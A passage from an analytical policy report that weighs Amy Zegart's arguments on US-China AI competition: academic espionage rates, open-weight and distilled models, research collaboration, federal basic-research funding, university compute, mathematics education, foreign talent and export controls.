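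Three of Zegart's Hoover colleagues, Larry Diamond, Matt Pottinger and Matthew Turpin, replied in The Stanford Review's *How Universities Should Respond to Chinese Government Interference*. Pottinger and Turpin had both worked on China at the National Security Council in the first Trump administration. The three agreed that the threat was serious, but noted that espionage is a crime and warned that using the word too broadly risks flawed prosecutions. They wrote that police and intelligence agencies should handle some problems, while others call for ordinary checks by universities, companies and funders.

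Turpin's signature matters because the article quotes him at length on how Chinese authorities put pressure on students' families. The three signers object to treating everyone who experiences this pressure as a spy, but they don't dispute that it exists. The article says in a closing note that it doesn't use "spying" in the legal sense. The signers' claim that Stanford is well ahead of many of its peers warrants some caution because they work there. Zegart did not sign the letter, so it doesn't necessarily reflect her views.

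### How common is academic espionage?

Truex tried to answer this with the record of the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against Chinese economic espionage that began in 2018. After 20 months, prosecutors had filed charges at just ten American universities and research institutes. They had evidence in only three cases that anyone had spied, or had stolen or passed on intellectual property. About 107,000 Chinese citizens were in science and engineering at American universities at graduate level or above. Truex calculates a crime rate of less than one in 10,000, apparently by counting one offender per institution. Counting only the three spying or intellectual property cases gives about one in 36,000.

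These rates count only prosecutions, so they leave out spies who were never caught. The Stanford investigation's sources say that the authorities usually prefer to cancel visas quietly, and legal collection never reaches a court. The true rate could be many times higher and still be very low. But prosecutors had a programme devoted to finding such cases, and the fact that they brought so few involving theft is at least some evidence that theft isn't routine on campus.

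The Hoover Institution's 2024 event page *Critical Issues in the US-China Science and Technology Relationship* says that steps including the China Initiative led to "pain, mistrust, and a climate of fear," particularly among students and scholars from China. The Justice Department ended the initiative in 2022 after accusations of racial profiling. The Stanford reporters regard such accusations as a way of silencing discussion of the subject.

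Congress has not settled the question since. At the March 2026 hearing where Johnson testified, university officials called the threats real but manageable, according to Lokmat Times' *US warns of China-linked campus threats* (2026). Suzanne Bonamici said in *Ranking Member Bonamici Delivers Opening Statement on Rising Costs of Higher Education* that nobody could easily quantify how foreign espionage affects students, or even whether it does. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had reported in January that foreign countries, chiefly China, try to improperly influence federally funded scientists. According to Legis1, the auditors found safeguards but also gaps in how agencies had assessed them.

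The debate is difficult partly because people count different things. Truex distinguishes between theft, compromising relationships and the loss of trained people, and warns that a policy aimed at one may make another worse. For example, according to Legis1, the House Select Committee on China's report *From Ph.D. to PLA* examined Chinese nationals who trained at American universities and later had jobs or other links with the Chinese military. Those links are a real security concern, but a graduate who takes a job in China has not necessarily stolen anything. Truex argues that mass visa restrictions and closer monitoring of Chinese researchers would harm American science and security in the long term. If so, they would also deprive the United States of some of the talent that Zegart considers most important.

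### Open models since 2025

When Zegart called secrecy a failing strategy, she named Meta as the only major American company with an open-weight model. Within weeks, in August 2025, OpenAI released two. Chinese open models have also improved greatly. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and within a day it displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched ranking for building web interfaces, a first for a Chinese model.

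Businesses also seem to want such models. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the head of the software company Kong says use of open-weight models surged over the previous quarter because the flagship models are too expensive. Mozilla's chief technology officer says cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less and are good enough for many routine tasks. These are impressions from people in the industry, but they fit Zegart's view that low prices and openness attract users.

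Distillation is harder to reconcile with Zegart's argument. Fortune reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of distilling their models. Both compete with the labs they accuse, so their accusations alone aren't proof. If they are right, Zegart's point about diffusion holds, because closed weights didn't stop the spread even though neither company offers its models in China. But releasing the weights would make copying easier still, whereas a closed company can at least watch for suspicious accounts and shut them down.

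Chinese labs may not keep releasing open models either. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says that government support contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open-weight models but isn't guaranteed to last. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* points to commercial pressure to close models, and says the state probably wouldn't spend the billions needed to keep open ones going. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites a Reuters report from the summer of 2026 that officials had met privately with Chinese labs to discuss restricting foreign access to their best models. In *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, Ryan Fedasiuk (2026) thinks the most powerful Chinese models are unlikely to remain free to download.

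But the signals are mixed. The day after Kimi K3 came out, Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, though he also warned about AI's advance in the same speech. The Strategist also cites Matt Sheehan, who worked on the stay-rate study and thinks openness has too many political advantages for the party to drop it.

Zegart took DeepSeek's openness as a sign of where the industry was going, but it may only have been a sensible choice for a company that was behind. Such a company gains users and reputation by giving its model away, and it has less to lose than a leader, which would give up its main advantage. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) leaves open whether China's approach reflects a real preference or an adaptation to necessity. If Chinese labs close their models as they catch up, necessity will look like the better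 explanation, and DeepSeek's example will be a poor guide for American companies that are still ahead. Closing those models would also leave more of the market for open models to American firms that want it.

### Working with Chinese scientists

The debate over scientific collaboration with China is older than the one over AI models, and it became more urgent in 2026. In August, Xinhua's *Scientists say U.S. will suffer if White House bars research with China* cited a Washington Post report that the White House was moving to dramatically restrict federally funded research with China. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with an obvious interest in the scientists' objections, but the reporting was the Post's. In November, Brookings published *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?*, in which experts disagree about the answer.

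Supporters of collaboration argue that the United States now has much to learn from China. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* describes China as a global leader in science and says that blanket restrictions would cut Americans off from its work. The number of US-Chinese joint papers has already fallen by some 20 percent. Shih and Wagner (2024), in *The Trap of Securitizing Science*, add that joint papers attract more citations than papers from either country alone. The citation gap is weaker evidence for collaboration than it seems, because strong scientists find foreign partners more easily and a joint paper has readers in two countries from the start.

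Anna Puglisi, a former American counterintelligence official, argues for caution. In a statement to the Senate, she said that China blurs the lines between public and private and between civilian and military, so its universities and companies aren't neutral partners. In the National Academies' *The Nature of the Geopolitical Challenge* (2025), she also rejects the common view that the United States needs China's help on problems such as climate change. Still, she doesn't want to end all collaboration. On the other side, the Quincy Institute objects to "overly broad, indiscriminate barriers," which doesn't rule out narrower ones.

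The disagreement is therefore largely about how much research to restrict. Truex, following a 2019 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, wants strict limits on a few subjects and none on the rest, because vague categories in between cause confusion. Zegart's general argument supports a similar approach, but she hasn't said which subjects she would restrict.

American attitudes to research collaboration seem to depend heavily on the partner's country. SCCEI's *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science* (2026) summarises a study that asked 1,249 policymakers and foreign policy experts about a proposed collaboration with either China or Germany. Unconditional support was 68 percent for the German version and 28 percent for the Chinese one. In a separate survey, scientists also favoured Germany, including those who had worked with colleagues in China.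 The gap appeared in all four fields tested, from robotics to environmental science.

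## What Zegart says the United States should do

Most of Zegart's proposals concern domestic policy. In the July 2025 interview for the Hoover Institution, she said her national AI strategy would include school mathematics, computing power for universities and closer work with allies. She also called for more federal money for basic research and a stronger effort to attract foreign researchers. She said China is copying the system that made the United States the world's leading innovator after the Second World War, while the United States is abandoning it.

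### Federal money for basic research

Zegart wants the federal government to spend more on basic research, especially at universities. She values venture capital, but its investors expect a return soon, and nobody can predict when or whether basic research will produce one. She calls federal funding "patient capital." Her usual example is Google, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, were graduate students at Stanford in the 1990s, when a federally funded project there was studying how to organise and search digital libraries. Their method of ranking web pages by the links that point to them grew out of that work. Venture capitalists invested later, when Page and Brin had a search engine to build a business on.

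Publicly funded research led to Google, a very profitable company, within a few years. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) better illustrates the need for patience. University research on the underlying science began in the 1940s, and medical scanners followed about three decades later. In 2001 a scan found the kidney cancer that was killing Zegart's father, and she credits the scan with giving him more than twenty extra years.

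Zegart correctly told Economy that federal spending on research and development (R&D), as a share of GDP, is a third of what it was at its peak in the 1960s. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026), which Zegart co-chairs, puts the share at 1.86 percent in 1964 and 0.63 percent in 2022. Official figures for fiscal 2024 show a similar share. According to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026), federal agencies committed $194 billion to R&D that year, or about 0.66 percent of GDP.

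But these figures cover all federal R&D, including weapons development and, in 1964, the Apollo programme. Only 24 percent of the 2024 money went to basic research. The board's data show that total American spending on basic research has doubled since 2000 after inflation, while the federal share fell from 58 to 40 percent. Federal funding for basic research therefore rose by a roughly estimated 40 percent or slightly less in real terms, while business funding more than tripled. The federal funding grew more slowly than the economy, but its decline relative to the economy was much milder than "a third of the peak" suggests.

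Zegart's other claim, that China's spending is rising six times faster, is almost certainly wrong for R&D as a whole. American R&D grew by about 4.4 percent a year after inflation between 2019 and 2024. At six times that rate, China's would have more than tripled in five years. The claim is more plausible if the American figure is federal funding for basic research, which has grown by about 1.3 percent a year since 2000. Chinese spending would then have to grow by about 8 percent a year.

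She also expected China to overtake the United States within a few years, but it had apparently already done so in total R&D spending. The National Science Board estimates that China spent $1.028 trillion in 2024 and the United States $1.009 trillion, adjusted for price differences. The United States still spends more on basic research, though the Stanford University review projects that China will pass it within a decade.

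If knowledge spreads as easily as Zegart says, China can read the results of American research for free, which calls this proposal into question. One answer is that much of what researchers learn never reaches a published paper, including how to get equipment to work and which promising ideas failed. People learn this by working alongside those who already know it, so a country that funds research gains trained people as well as results, provided they stay.

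Another objection is that companies now fund 34 percent of American basic research, so perhaps they could do more of it. The Stanford review replies that most corporate R&D is applied and proprietary, so outsiders can't easily build on it. ITIF's *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 5* accepts the need for federal money but would make "not losing to China" its top mission. Zegart's examples of MRI and cryptography are evidence against steering research that closely, because the early researchers didn't have those uses in mind. But wartime university research on radar was aimed at an enemy and succeeded.

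Politicians often cite China when they ask for research money. Pielke (2026) gives several examples in *China and the Endless Frontier*, including a letter that Senator Adam Schiff sent to President Trump in August 2026. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $53 billion for basic research, but Congress provided only $39 billion. The Stanford review says that university research spending, which reached $108.8 billion in 2023, is probably now much lower because of recent cuts. Zegart stresses that the erosion began long before Trump, under presidents of both parties, though she says it has accelerated.

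She also blames universities. She agrees that they have become a monoculture with too little room for other views, and she thinks they have explained their work badly. Major technology executives have asked her why university research matters. Lab to Launch, a project of her Technology Policy Accelerator, collects data on how university research leads to products so that taxpayers can see what they get for their money.

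The project will be more convincing if it counts failures too. Zegart herself says that most emerging technologies never emerge, and success stories like Google's can't show the average return on research spending. When she took the case to Washington with Stanford scientists and engineers, they found support in both parties. She admits to some selection bias, since the people most eager to meet them already thought the subject was important.

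### Computing power for universities

Zegart wants the government to treat computing power as national infrastructure. She says that in 2024 Princeton University had to use its endowment to buy 300 advanced Nvidia chips, while Meta bought 350,000 of the same chips. A university that can't train a large model has to study whatever companies choose to release. A national facility would give researchers time on shared machines, along with data and software that few universities could maintain alone.

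The National Science Foundation opened a small version in January 2024, a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computers, data and models contributed by federal agencies and companies. A bipartisan bill would make the resource permanent. Zegart complained in July 2025 that it had stalled, although the idea dated from the first Trump administration and the Biden administration had supported it. The White House's research priorities for fiscal 2027 include wider access to research infrastructure, according to the National Science Board, but they don't provide money for chips.

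Economy asked whether DeepSeek had weakened the case by showing how much researchers can do with less advanced hardware. Zegart partly agreed. She said doctoral students in computer science were excited because interesting research turned out to need less computing power than people had thought. She added that the gap between universities and the largest companies had narrowed but was still big.

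Upkeep may be a more serious problem, because AI chips fall behind within a few years, while the highways to which Zegart compares computing power last for decades. Congress would have to keep paying for new hardware, and its record on the CHIPS and Science Act isn't encouraging. Economy suggested that Nvidia might offer universities chips at a reduced price, and Zegart liked the idea. That would cost taxpayers less, but it would make academics depend on the goodwill of the industry they study.

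### School mathematics

Zegart calls American schooling a national security crisis. She told Economy that the United States ranks 34th in the world in mathematics, and that its share of top performers is half of Canada's and a third of South Korea's. Her ranking comes from the 2022 round of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. According to the Stanford University review, 7 percent of American pupils reached the highest level in mathematics in that round, compared with 41 percent of Singaporeans and 12 percent of Canadians, so Zegart slightly overstates the gap with Canada.

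Results from the 2025 round are now out, and American science scores are better than Zegart's description of the country's schools would suggest. Moore (2026), in *US's STEM workforce a national security and economic crisis*, reports an American score of 502, above the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But the gap between strong and weak American pupils was 298 points, wider than in about 78 other school systems. National tests support Zegart's view that mathematics is getting worse, since average scores in fourth and eighth grade are below 2019 levels.

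Zegart recommends setting standards and measuring schools against them. She jokes that teaching to the test is bad but not teaching to it is worse. She also hopes AI can tutor pupils, answering the same question five times without impatience.

Federal law has already required American schools to test mathematics every year in grades three to eight for about two decades, so too little testing probably isn't the main problem. The main problem may be a shortage of teachers. According to the Stanford review, the number of new science and mathematics teachers has fallen over a decade from about 31,000 a year to roughly 20,000. In 2012, about 30 percent of mathematics teachers had no degree in a relevant subject.

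Better schooling would also take a long time to produce researchers, since a ten-year-old who gets a better teacher in 2027 might finish a doctorate in the early 2040s. For staffing research laboratories, the number of excellent mathematicians matters more than the national ranking. Seven percent of American teenagers is far more people than 41 percent of Singapore's, but China has about four times the American population. No plausible improvement in American schools would offset that advantage, so Zegart has good reason to want foreign researchers as well.

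The Trump administration also wants more home-grown technical workers, but of a different kind. According to the STEM Education Coalition's *Building America's STEM Workforce Starts with STEM Education*, a July 2026 White House report stresses technical training, community colleges and apprenticeships. Those could help the country build and use new technology, but they would do less to produce the researchers who invent it.

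### Foreign researchers and Chinese students

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base*, urge policymakers to stop assuming that the world's best AI researchers want to study in the United States and stay there. They want the country to compete much more aggressively to attract and keep these researchers. The idea was already circulating in Washington in 2021, when CSIS's *Winning the Tech Talent Competition* described the ability to attract foreign talent as perhaps the only lasting advantage the United States has over China.

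American science depends heavily on foreigners. According to the National Science Board, people on temporary visas earned 61 percent of American doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024 and more than half of those in engineering. About three-quarters of temporary visa holders who earn science and engineering doctorates are still in the country after five years, and about two-thirds after ten, the board's data show. Neufeld (2026) told Congress in March that most skilled immigrants arrive as students, move to a temporary work visa and then seek permanent residence. Those who came as students are also more innovative than other skilled immigrants. Cutting student visas therefore reduces the supply of researchers for years.

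*Brain Freeze* (Clemens, Neufeld and Nice, 2025) examines the potential effects of a lasting one-third drop in the number of foreign science and technology graduates. Reason's *The real cost of turning away foreign talent* (2026) cites an estimate that a loss of that size could make the American economy 0.7 to 1.3 percent smaller. Any such estimate depends on how many Americans would take the vacant places and how productive they would be.

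Limits on Chinese students could backfire because most of those who finish a doctorate in the United States stay. If the United States turned away 100 Chinese doctoral students, then at the historical stay rate of about 90 percent, it would keep ten from taking their training back to China but lose ninety who would have worked in America. Some of the ninety would go to Canada or Britain, but many would remain in China. Such a ban would also have done little to stop DeepSeek, since most of the researchers who wrote its papers never left China. According to Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, the 2026 update of the DeepSeek study concludes that visa curbs or export controls alone can't close the talent gap.

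The security case for limits is that one engineer who returns to China and works on missile guidance could do more harm than many graduates in other subjects could offset. Some students also face official pressure on their families or hold Chinese state scholarships with conditions attached, and refusing a visa is easier than proving a crime years later.

These are good arguments for careful screening in a few military subjects. Trump took a narrower approach like this in 2020, when he barred Chinese graduate students with ties to institutions that support the Chinese military's acquisition of technology. The arguments are weaker for limiting Chinese students in general, because most do unrelated work and most graduates stay. American defence companies rely on some 110,000 foreign-born science and technology graduates, 85 percent of whom have become citizens, according to analysts cited in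 the Stanford University review.

Another objection, which applies to all foreign workers, is that companies use them to replace Americans with cheaper labour. According to the Hoover Institution, this concern was the official reason the White House began charging $100,000 in September 2025 for each new H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled employees. Even if some employers do this, a flat fee is a blunt remedy, because a large technology company can pay it for a star researcher much more easily than a startup can.

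The government's stated aims have since moved closer to Zegart's. Graham (2026), in *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*, reports that a strategy published in August 2026 promises to attract and retain top foreign talent in fields critical to national security. The 2025 National Security Strategy had said that global talent "undercuts American workers."

The United States has instead been taking in fewer foreign students. Brookings' *How the Trump administration is eroding the immigrant talent pipeline* (2026) projects that the country issued 29 percent fewer student visas in 2025, and estimates that 1.2 million people are waiting for permanent residence. Foreign enrolment in science and engineering fell by 9 percent between 2024 and 2025, and by 24 percent among master's students. In October 2026 the economist Paola Sapienza warned in the Hoover Institution's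 *America Is Closing the Door to Talent* that the rules for recruiting scientists and engineers were changing with little public attention.

### Allies, companies and universities

Zegart would speed up programmes that let the United States and its allies share data, talent and computing power. She also wants companies to act in the national interest without waiting for the government to ask. Economy recalled that Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary under Biden, had brought companies into joint projects such as teaching digital skills abroad. Zegart praised Raimondo but said such partnerships often leave out universities. She would give industry, government and academia equal standing.

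This is the least developed of her proposals. In the interview she named no country, programme or budget. Allies also compete with the United States for the same researchers. Between 2017 and 2023 the number of foreign students fell by 3 percent in the United States but rose by 85 percent in Canada and 72 percent in Britain. Allies would not easily replace China as a scientific partner either, since American scientists still write more papers with colleagues in China than in any other country.

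Allies matter most where they have something the United States lacks. In the 1990s, American national laboratories developed much of the laser technology behind the machines that now make the most advanced chips. The US government licensed it to ASML, a Dutch company, and nobody objected. ASML is now the only manufacturer of these machines, so the United States needs Dutch cooperation to keep them out of China.

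### Export controls

Zegart and Johnston don't oppose export controls, which in AI mainly restrict sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them. They argue in the 2025 policy brief that controls and investment in computing can't by themselves meet the challenge of China's growing supply of researchers. The Stanford review says that controls can gain time, but that officials too often treat that as the goal and neglect measures such as immigration reform.

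Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, told the House Select Committee on China in April 2026 that computing power was "the single most important input to winning," according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026). He urged Congress to maintain chip controls, close loopholes and set penalties that deter violations. At the same hearing, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, cited a $2.5 billion chip smuggling case. Smuggling on that scale suggests that Chinese buyers want the chips badly and can get around the controls.

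The two positions are compatible, because the most important input may not be enough on its own. They may also describe different shortages. China awards more science and engineering doctorates than the United States but has far less computing power, so it is probably short of chips. American companies have the computing power but rely on foreigners for much of their research talent. If the two countries' shortages do differ, the United States could sensibly deny China chips and recruit more researchers at the same time.

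Zegart emphasises talent more than Alperovitch does. In the Hoover Institution's *The 2026 US Talent Report*, she and Johnston write that people are harder to develop, stockpile or replace than the chips and weapons by which governments usually measure the competition. They treat DeepSeek as a warning about talent. Someone who shares Alperovitch's view could reply that a company that did so well with limited hardware would do even better with more, which is a reason to keep export controls. Controls can also take effect within months, while improving schools takes decades. But controls are worth much less if the United States doesn't use the time they provide.

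Recent policy has gone against both Alperovitch's call for tighter chip controls and Zegart's call for more researchers. Trump loosened the controls by allowing some sales of H200 chips to China, and the fall in student visas has reduced the supply of researchers.
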